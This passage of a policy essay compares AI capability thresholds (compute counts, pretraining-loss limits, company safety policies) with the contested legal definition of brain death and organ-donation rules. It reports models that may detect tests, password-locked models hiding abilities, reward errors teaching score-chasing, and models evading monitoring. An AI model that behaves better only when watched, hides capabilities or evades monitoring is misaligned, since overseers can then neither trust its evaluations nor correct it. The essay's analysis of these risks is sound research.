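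机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports how four recent Claude models scored on Anthropic's automated checks for misbehavior, in which lower scores are better. The scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, down to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it was in a test, so we can't tell from these scores whether it behaves better in general or only when it thinks someone is checking.

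### Below 10^26

A compute threshold avoids all these difficulties, since a model's behavior can't affect the number of operations used to train it. But that number has turned out to be a poor guide to what the model can do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer. His essay is mainly about whether labs should limit a different training measure, pretraining loss. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed the same fact that day.

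Outsiders had assumed much larger numbers. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27. That figure was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models.

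Anthropic didn't publish a count for each model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hadn't left out the later stages of training. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" would still be accurate if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

The definitions in the California and New York laws leave out any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. Anthropic presumably remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, and it publishes reports on its models anyway. But Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. Such a developer could have one of the most capable models in the world and no duties under either law.

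This happens because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The 10^26 figure first appeared in October 2023. If the sixfold rate held for the next three years, a model that needed 10^26 operations then would need fewer than 5 × 10^23 by late 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut would make up for about 15 months of progress, so it would be useful but temporary.

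The finding doesn't show that governments should stop counting operations. It is a weak objection to using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but a strong one to using it to define which models can be dangerous. Heim and Koessler, who had defended compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also advised regulators to update the number and add other measures. The European Commission can consider other measures because it has the power to designate smaller models, but California's definition has no such exception.

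### Checking the tests afterward

Doctors and AI testers both exclude confounders, and both test only part of what the law covers. Doctors don't test the hypothalamus, and AI testers try only a few of the many routes to catastrophe. But when brain death tests err, they mostly classify people as dead who don't meet the legal definition, while compute counts and weak elicitation mostly miss models that are dangerous.

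Neurologists can check their tests against what later happens to patients, as Schwab did, but AI testers have no comparable record, and waiting to see whether a released model causes harm is a poor way to build one. Most models that could help someone start a pandemic will never be used by a capable attacker who wants to start one, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that the test was right.

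Doctors also test patients who can't adapt to the examination. A brainstem that still responds to carbon dioxide can't suppress a breath when it is being tested. Earlier examinations also don't affect how later patients respond, whereas old benchmark questions can end up in the next model's training data.

AI testers can partly make up for this by building models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. The results were less reliable when they had no good examples and could only reward the model for better answers, which is discouraging for anyone testing for a skill that nobody on their team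 has.

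## Can a definition be revised once institutions depend on it?

When a legal definition and its tests disagree, a legislature can change the definition. American law required the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but doctors were declaring patients dead while the hypothalamus still worked. A national committee spent about two years on the obvious fix, amending a few words of the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), but stopped without agreeing on a text.

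### The attempt to rewrite the UDDA

Much of the pressure came from people who supported brain death and wanted the law to describe it better. The neurologist Ariane Lewis was among those who made this case in 2019, in *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States*. In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, she explains that the UDDA gives hospitals no guidance on whether doctors need a family's consent before testing for brain death, or on what to do when relatives object.

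A few states have filled the gap in different ways. California and New York require hospitals to reasonably accommodate objections but give little detail. Illinois requires doctors to consider religious beliefs when they determine the time of death. In New Jersey, if doctors know that a patient's religion rejects brain death, they continue the ventilator and all other treatment until the heart stops. So whether a patient is legally dead can still depend on the state, which a uniform act was supposed to prevent.

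The Uniform Law Commission set up a drafting committee in 2021 and invited more than 100 observers from medicine, organ procurement and advocacy groups. By the summer of 2023 the committee was discussing two alternatives. Both appear in the commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a meeting draft. Neither the commission nor the committee had approved the draft.

Option 1 kept the 1980 wording almost unchanged. Option 2 changed "irreversible" to the weaker "permanent" in both halves of the definition. It also replaced the phrase about the entire brain with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes.

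That would have ended the argument about the hypothalamus, since hormones aren't on the list, but it would have done so by writing the tests into the law. Coma without breathing or reflexes is almost exactly the President's Commission's example of operational criteria, the third of Capron and Kass's four levels. Capron and Kass wanted legislators to stay at the second level because medicine changes. That concern is weaker here than usual, because the Harvard committee listed the same three signs in 1968 and doctors still look for them.

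The draft also had optional sections, printed in the square brackets that drafters use for provisions a state may leave out:

- Hospitals would give the family a reasonable time to gather at the bedside before stopping support.
- They would make a reasonable effort to notify the patient's representative before testing for brain death.
- A person could refuse in advance to be declared dead by brain criteria, and the hospital would have to comply.

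The third optional section is the conscience clause that the President's Commission had rejected in 1981. With two definitions and three optional sections, states could have enacted 16 different versions of an act meant to be uniform.

Lewis says most of the doctors who wrote to the commission wanted the law to match the tests, and her own preferred wording is close to Option 2. Michael Nair-Collins, of Florida State University's medical school, argues instead that the tests should match the law. Doctors would then have to check whether the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland still release hormones, which Lewis says no country requires. The Catholic bishops also wanted to keep the words "entire brain" in the law.

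In the fall of 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely.

### Why the revision stopped

Lewis reports that the commission feared people's views of death were too diverse for a revised act to be widely adopted. Thumma and colleagues, who were the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, gave a similar account a few months later. They wrote that the search for a broadly accepted definition needed more time, partly to see how changes in medical standards would fare in hospitals and in court. They insisted that the effort was only paused, and added that revising a statute "faces different hurdles, than initial drafting in a comparative statutory void".

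Robert Truog, the Harvard ethicist who considers brain death a legal fiction, uses the word "abandon" to describe the end of the effort to revise the UDDA. In his 2025 commentary on Clinton's history of the UDDA, *The Enigma of Brain Death*, he attributes this outcome to a change in the science. During the deliberations it became clear that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis, which contradicted a belief behind the original act. Truog thinks this led to disagreement that nobody could resolve.

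His explanation accounts for the disagreement better than for the failure. Shewmon had published his cases of long survival in 1998, so that evidence was already 25 years old. The UDDA's drafters also disagreed about what death is, but they got their law through by leaving the question open.

The consequence of failing to agree had changed. In 1980 it was half a dozen competing statutes, with judges in other states working out the law during murder trials. In 2023 it was keeping the UDDA, which most of the participants could accept. The bishops preferred it to Option 2, and a neurologist who wanted Option 2 might still have preferred it to a new act that let any patient opt out of brain death. A revision was therefore harder to agree on than the first statute, because it had to be better than a law that hospitals had used for forty years. This explanation is an inference, though it fits the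 committee leaders' remark about the void.

Lewis now suspects that the United States needs a national solution. Reformers would then not have to persuade fifty legislatures, but they would still face the same disagreements among neurologists, bishops and philosophers.

### Permanence and the restarted circulation

Doctors did not wait for the statute to change, and many organ donors are not brain dead. In donation after circulatory death, a family decides to withdraw life support from a patient who has no hope of a meaningful recovery. After the heart stops, doctors watch for a few minutes and then declare death under the UDDA's heart-lung criterion.

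The act requires "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", but a few minutes after the heart stops, a resuscitation team might still be able to restart it. Doctors rely instead on permanence, which means that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it, because the family has decided against that. This is the second of the two fictions that Shah, Truog and Miller identified in 2011. Option 2 would have written the permanence standard into law.

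A newer procedure makes even the weaker word hard to apply. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons wait until the treating doctors have declared death, then use a pump to restore the flow of warm, oxygenated blood to the donor's organs so that they don't deteriorate. The pump supplies either the abdomen alone or both the abdomen and the chest, including the heart. In both versions, the surgeons block the arteries to the head before starting the pump, so that the brain gets no blood.

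Critics say normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) reverses the condition on which doctors declared the person dead. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says that declaring circulatory death means nobody will try to reestablish circulation, but that NRP reestablishes it. She describes NRP as "taking organs from people who are no longer dead."

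AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of American organ procurement organizations, stresses that the patient's own doctors determine death, independently of the donation process. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects the surgeons of declaring death to suit themselves, but not to Ross, who objects to what happens after death is declared.

A better defense of normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is that only blood flow to the brain matters in determining death. A memo to the transplant network from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025) cites a British and Canadian proposal for "maintaining the permanence principle" during NRP. If death is the permanent end of circulation to the brain, a pump that supplies blood to the liver does not change whether the donor is dead.

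But the UDDA's first ground for declaring death is the loss of circulation, with no mention of the brain. The President's Commission explained that this ground applies only when nobody can restore or replace the circulation. The defense is much closer to the view of Bernat, Culver and Gert that all death is brain death, which the Commission had declined to write into the act.

The defense also changes what makes the loss permanent. In ordinary donation after circulatory death, the loss is permanent because no one intervenes. In NRP, it is permanent because surgeons keep blood from returning to the brain when they restart circulation.

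On November 21, 2025, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American organ system, warned its members that it had verified reports of blood reaching donors' brains during normothermic regional perfusion. *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (OPTN, 2025) describes such events as extremely rare. They could happen if a clamp failed, if the donor's arteries had an unusual layout, or if blood flowed through smaller vessels that nobody had noticed. The United States had no national standard for the procedure, and many hospitals and procurement organizations had written their own.

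The notice recommended that surgeons block each artery separately, then cut it above the block and let it drain, so that any blood leaking past the clamp runs out instead of reaching the brain. One clamp across several arteries was not acceptable, because it might slip or fail to close them all.

In May 2026 the network's president, John Magee, sent members a stricter version. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* tells surgical teams not to use paralyzing drugs, since a paralyzed donor can't show the movement or breath that would reveal blood flow to the brain. If signs of life appear, the team must immediately return the donor to the doctors who had been treating them. A person whom doctors have declared dead would then become a patient again. The instruction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the doctors had declared something irreversible.

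These were still only recommendations. The network's board approved the first phase of national rules on November 6, 2026, to take effect on December 6. NPR reports that the rules call for cutting the vessels as well as clamping them, and recommend against paralyzing drugs.

Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first told HRSA about the cases of restored blood flow, thinks the rules add little, because most surgeons already clamp and cut. She also objects that the network adopted them on an emergency basis before the public could comment. Magee's letter in May had promised a comment period for any policy on NRP. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp called the policy "the cart before the horse", because the basic questions about NRP remain unresolved.

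Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, replied that the procedure is ethical and, done properly, safe. He also has a strong practical argument, since more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and about 12 a day die because there aren't enough organs.

The new rules deal with blood reaching the brain and leave open whether the donor is legally dead while the pump is running. The drafters of 1980 left questions open about how their two standards are related, and transplant officials are now working out some of the answers in instructions about clamps. Having these instructions is probably safer for donors than having none, but it's a strange way to revise a definition of death, and few people outside the field will notice the revision.

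### Who can change an AI threshold

Medical practice changed while the wording of the definition stayed the same. A compute threshold goes out of date for a different reason. A limit of 10^26 operations needs no reinterpretation, but models below it become more capable as developers learn to do more with the same computation.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislature has given it. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, has to approve the change, but either can block it by objecting within three months. Either can also extend that period by another three months.

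The Commission has the power to update the threshold, but despite calls to do so, the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026. The Act gives two reasons for an update, and they can support opposite changes. As hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed 10^25, which is a reason to raise the number if the aim is to cover only the leading models. But better algorithms let models below 10^25 do things that once required a leading model. If the aim is to cover dangerous abilities, that is a reason to lower it. The Commission has to decide what the threshold is for before it can choose between them.

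California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department cannot change the definitions itself, because that takes a new law, but they will at least be reconsidered regularly. No state had a similar duty to ask each year whether "all functions of the entire brain" was still the right phrase.

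| Rule | Who can change it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| UDDA | Each state's legislature | National revision paused in 2023 |
| Tests for brain death | Medical societies | New guidelines in 2010 and 2023 |
| EU's 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Unchanged as of July 2026 |
| California's 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |
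| Company thresholds | The company | Several rewrites since 2023 |

### Companies that rewrite their own rules

The last row shows the opposite problem. An AI company can change its thresholds as soon as its management agrees, and the companies have often done so.

Some changes were corrections. The first policies, in 2023, described abilities that no model had, so the companies writing them were guessing which ones would matter and how to test for them. Companies have also disagreed about what to include. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its *Preparedness Framework* tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

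Other changes are harder to see as corrections. OpenAI's April 2025 version also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stronger security, Anthropic narrowed the requirements for that security so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights. The change may have been realistic, since insiders are very hard to stop, but the timing made it look as though the company had lowered the requirement to match the security it already had.

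The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its competitors carry on, the most capable models will come from the companies that care least about safety. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is also when the company has the best reason to withdraw it. Outsiders who had relied on the promise had no vote on the change.

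California's law now makes revision somewhat harder. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may still loosen the framework.

### A limit on pretraining loss

If the number of operations poorly predicts what a model can do, legislators and companies might replace it with a better measurement. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4.

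A language model starts out by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure how well it has gone, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

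and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25 percent, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November had 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit.

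Pachocki wants developers to state in advance what would justify moving the line for dangerous AI capabilities. The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) contains no conditions under which its wording should change.

Loss also falls when engineers find a way to train a better model with the same computation, an improvement that doesn't change the count of operations. Developers can measure pretraining loss before they begin reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and behave as its developer wants.

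The measure has been changing quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, while the committee on the UDDA didn't finish its work in the two years it had.

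Average loss per token depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens, which complicates comparisons between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word in two and gives each half 50 percent. It has predicted the word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is easy, which seems right, since one could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

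Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that he showed this using OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
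| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made hardly any progress between 2023 and late 2025.

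Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse. It could change how training winds down, or train for a slightly different objective, and still end up with an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers buy capability rather than pretraining loss, so a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

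*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model could evade a perplexity limit. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. But if it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick. To catch subtler ones, auditors would need to be able to inspect the training data and methods, and some changes might have innocent reasons.

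The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining might push companies toward the riskier approach of applying far more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan's evidence that larger base models turn out better behaved is preliminary, by his own account, and comes from the audit scores that may partly reflect the models' skill at noticing tests. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

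He would keep loss as an early warning, but also measure a model's capability after all training, test whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research. This describes the danger more completely, but it is much harder to write as a rule, because somebody has to decide what happens when the measurements conflict.

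Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on loss would be worth having. They worry mainly that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, several months of accumulated progress could arrive at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, raised a more basic problem with any such scheme. He said nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If so, the condition for changing the limit is as unsettled as the limit itself, and developers would either be stuck at the first limit or convince themselves to exceed it.

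### Choosing how hard revision should be

The history of the UDDA suggests that AI definitions should be easy to change, but recent history also shows the risk of changing them too readily. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs produced more capable models, while growing evidence suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a legislature that had acted on it and stopped paying attention to pretraining would have done so about a year before OpenAI's pretraining began to improve seven times as fast.

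An automatic formula would have a similar weakness. Since Ho and colleagues put algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year, a law could divide its compute threshold by six every January. A threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. That might be right if the law is meant to catch a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon. But the sixfold figure estimates a past trend, and if progress slowed, the formula would keep covering harmless models until someone repealed it.

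A regulator with the power to change the threshold and a duty to explain the change seems better than either a formula or a fixed figure. The European arrangement is close to this, although it doesn't force the Commission to act. A legislature could add an expiry date, so that the threshold lapses unless the regulator confirms or replaces it. Inaction would then no longer keep the existing text in force, as it did for the old definition of death in 2023. A deadlocked committee could let the threshold lapse, which would be unacceptable for the legal definition of death, but a month without a reporting threshold would just make some reports late.

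It also makes sense to treat tightening a threshold differently from loosening it. A company that tightens its own threshold bears most of the consequences if the change is a mistake, so it should be free to do so immediately. Loosening one puts much of the risk on other people, so a law could require notice before the change takes effect, and perhaps an outside review, instead of an explanation up to 30 days afterward.

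Revision is likely to get harder with time. By 2023, hospitals, transplant programs, insurers and courts had built their routines around the UDDA, and each had something to lose if it changed. Much less depends on the 10^26 threshold so far. A few companies have compliance staff who apply it, and others may be planning models that stay just under it. If the number is wrong, it will be easier to change at California's first review than at a later one.

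## Who may draw the line, and will the public accept it?

An AI company can rewrite its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it usually also decides whether its models have crossed them. American law doesn't let transplant surgeons declare their own donors dead. In July 1968 the Uniform Law Commissioners approved a model statute on organ donation, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. It barred the doctor who determined a donor's time of death from taking part in removing or transplanting the organs. Every state had adopted the act by 1973, and a 2006 revision kept the rule.

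A transplant surgeon may have a patient who will die without a new heart, and a possible donor whose organs are getting worse by the hour. Even an honest surgeon might then dismiss a doubtful reflex. The donor's family can't easily check the surgeon's judgment, so barring transplant surgeons from declaring a donor dead also protects careful surgeons from suspicion. New Jersey's statute goes further and bars anyone with a potentially significant conflict of interest over obtaining the organs from making the declaration. In Britain, neither of the two doctors who perform the tests may belong to the transplant team.

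These rules govern who applies the tests. They don't govern who writes them, and the Harvard committee had a transplant surgeon among its members.

### Japan after the Wada transplant

On August 8, 1968, three days after the Harvard report came out, the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, at Sapporo Medical College. The donor was a 21-year-old man who had been in a swimming accident. The 18-year-old recipient lived for 83 days.

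The newspapers celebrated the transplant at first. Then other doctors asked whether the donor had really been dead and whether the recipient had been ill enough to need a new heart. Wada's team had controlled the decisions about both patients and left few records that could settle either question. Prosecutors investigated Wada for homicide and dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence.

Japan's next heart transplant took place in February 1999. The Wada scandal can't explain the whole gap of more than 30 years, though it is often blamed for it. Most hospitals elsewhere also stopped doing heart transplants in the early 1970s, because recipients' immune systems kept rejecting the organs, and resumed only when better drugs arrived around 1980. The scandal is a more plausible cause of the delay after that, though Japanese lawyers and doctors also disagreed about brain death for other reasons,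 and a 1984 transplant at the University of Tsukuba led to a new criminal complaint.

Japan's 1997 Organ Transplant Law was an unusual compromise. Doctors could declare someone dead by brain criteria only if that person had agreed in writing both to donate organs and to be diagnosed that way, and the family did not object. Two patients with identical injuries could have different legal statuses because only one had signed a card. The philosopher Masahiro Morioka defended this arrangement in *Reconsidering Brain Death* (2001) as a way to respect people who disagree about what death is.

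The law produced only 86 donors in nearly 13 years. Children under 15 could not give valid consent and so could not donate, which led families to raise money to take children with failing hearts abroad for transplants. The Diet, Japan's parliament, revised the law in July 2009. Since July 2010, families have been able to consent if the patient left no objection, and children have been able to be donors.

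The number of brain-dead donors in Japan rose from 7 in 2009 to 44 in 2011. Over the same two years, the number who donated after their hearts stopped fell from 98 to 68, so the total rose only from 105 to 112. Some of the new brain-dead donors would probably have given kidneys anyway under the old rules. They could now give hearts and livers too, which is a gain, but the figures don't show that the public had become more willing to donate.

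### A television program and a donor registry

Britain had published its criteria in 1976 without much public argument. On October 13, 1980, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast *Transplants: Are the Donors Really Dead?*, which featured American patients who had recovered after doctors supposedly considered them brain dead. British neurologists replied that none of the patients would have met the British criteria.

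Transplant doctors later reported that kidney donation fell after the broadcast and took about 15 months to recover. The timing makes it likely that the program had some effect, but there was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about it. The reports also don't show whether families refused more often or hospital doctors stopped raising the subject with them.

Something similar happened in the United States in 2025. In July the Department of Health and Human Services published the results of an investigation into the organization that arranged organ donation in Kentucky. Investigators reviewed 351 cases in which a donation was authorized but never completed. They found concerning features in 103, and concluded that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when the procurement process began. The New York Times published its own investigation at about the same time.

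Donate Life America, which runs the national donor registry, estimated that about 170 people a day removed themselves in the week after the coverage, the Associated Press later reported. That was ten times as many as in the same week of 2024. The estimate left out the state registries, through which most Americans sign up. A tenfold jump in one week is hard to explain without the news stories. The effect of the removals on transplants is much less certain, because very few registered people die in circumstances that allow donation, and those who left might have been unlikely to become donors anyway.

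Most of the worrying cases seem to have involved donation after the heart stops rather than brain death, but someone leaving the registry may not have cared about the difference. Separating the surgeon from the declaration of death hadn't prevented the problem, since the procurement organization's staff were the ones accused of pressing hospitals to continue when patients showed signs of awareness.

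### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

Jahi McMath, the 13-year-old whose later movements divided neurologists, went into Children's Hospital Oakland on December 9, 2013, for throat surgery to treat sleep apnea. She bled heavily afterward and her heart stopped. On December 12 doctors declared her brain dead. Her mother refused to accept this, and a judge appointed a child neurologist from Stanford, who repeated the tests and agreed with the hospital. On December 24 the judge ruled that Jahi was dead under California law.

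In January 2014 the county coroner issued a death certificate for McMath and released her, still on a ventilator, to her mother. The family flew her to New Jersey. The President's Commission had worried that a patient who was alive in one state could become legally dead on crossing into another. McMath's case was the reverse, because New Jersey treated her as a living patient, first in a hospital and then in an apartment. She died after surgery on June 22, 2018, and has two death certificates, dated four and a half years apart.

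New Jersey could do this because its 1991 statute includes a religious exemption that Orthodox Jewish groups had sought. A doctor may not declare death by brain criteria if there is reason to believe that this would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs. The patient is then legally dead only when the heart and breathing stop. The statute also bars insurers from refusing to pay for a patient's care because of those beliefs.

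The exemption avoids forcing a disputed answer on a family that rejects it. But its protection is uneven, because an atheist who finds Shewmon's arguments convincing gets none. It also depends on the beliefs of a patient who can no longer explain them, and in McMath's case the patient was a child.

Other people bear some of the burden. Rachel Aviv reported in her 2018 New Yorker article *What Does It Mean to Die?* that Medicaid paid roughly $150,000 a week for McMath's hospital care in New Jersey. Someone who could recover may also go without an intensive care bed. But hospitals and taxpayers can see these burdens and limit them.

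Her status also affected how much money her family could claim in California. They sued the Oakland hospital, and could recover the cost of lifetime care for her brain injury only if she was alive. In 2017 a judge allowed them to argue that she was, although another judge had already found her dead. The attempt to keep a single legal status for every purpose had failed even within one state, at least until a jury could hear the evidence.

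### Refusing the test

A family can also try to prevent the declaration by blocking the examination. In June, Ma (2026) reported in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* that the family of two-year-old Annelise Camp was suing to stop Texas Children's Hospital from testing her for brain death. State leaders and anti-abortion groups sided with the family.

The Texas definition of death depends on a doctor's opinion, by ordinary standards of medical practice, that all spontaneous brain function has irreversibly ceased. It doesn't mention consent to testing. Judges elsewhere have disagreed about whether parents can refuse testing. In 2016, a Montana judge let a six-year-old boy's mother decide, while a Virginia judge let a hospital test a two-year-old girl over her parents' objections.

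The parents in such cases have a reasonable medical argument as well as a religious one. The buildup of carbon dioxide during the apnea test could harm an injured brain that is still working, and doctors would ask the family before giving an ordinary patient a test that offered her so little benefit. Hospitals argue that the test can't be optional if the law treats death as a fact, because a patient could then remain legally alive indefinitely if her family refused it.

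AI developers could exploit such a rule more easily than parents could. If duties begin only when a test shows that a model is dangerous, a company has a reason not to run the test, or to stop before it becomes informative. The remedy is to attach a consequence to not knowing whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this voluntarily when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. A legislature could require this of every developer by treating any model above a certain size as dangerous until its developer has tested it properly.

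### What people believe

In the Ohio survey, only a third of people thought a brain-dead person was legally dead, but when interviewers described a brain-dead patient, about 86 percent said the patient was dead. The idea seems easier to accept than the term "brain dead" suggests. But about a third of respondents also classed a patient in a vegetative state as dead, so many were probably not applying the whole-brain standard.

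Another survey bears on whether the public could accept brain death as an openly acknowledged legal fiction. Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin (2015), in *Abandoning the dead donor rule?*, asked 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma who could not breathe unaided, and told them explicitly that removing the organs would cause the patient's death. Even so, 71 percent thought the donation should be legal, and 67 percent would want to donate their own organs in that situation.

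That is some evidence against the fear that donation depends on people believing the donor is already dead. It is weaker evidence about what a family would do at the bedside, because answering an online question about a hypothetical coma is much easier than agreeing to let a surgeon end your daughter's life. A large minority of respondents would also refuse, and losing a third of donors would mean many more deaths among patients waiting for organs.

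The AI industry starts with less trust as it tries to draw its lines. The Pew Research Center reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Moving a decision from a company to a regulator might therefore remove a conflict of interest without making the public much happier with the decision.

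### Anthropic finds that it has met its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced that it had crossed one of the thresholds in its own safety policy. It had rewritten the policy that February, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the new version the most significant update yet. One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and there are two ways to meet it.

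The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

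Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability. The second way requires a gain of 20 points in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because experiments also need chips and time to run.

Anthropic disclosed its finding in the documents for its stock market launch. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes and compares the successive versions. In the first, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

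The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible. The system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the company's rate of progress, including progress from models it hasn't built yet. The policy's threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or *expects* a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months earlier, so a company that waited for them would act late.

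However, an outsider can't check an expectation by testing a model. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. A doctor would have the same difficulty explaining to a family why he had declared a patient dead based on what an examination would probably show next month.

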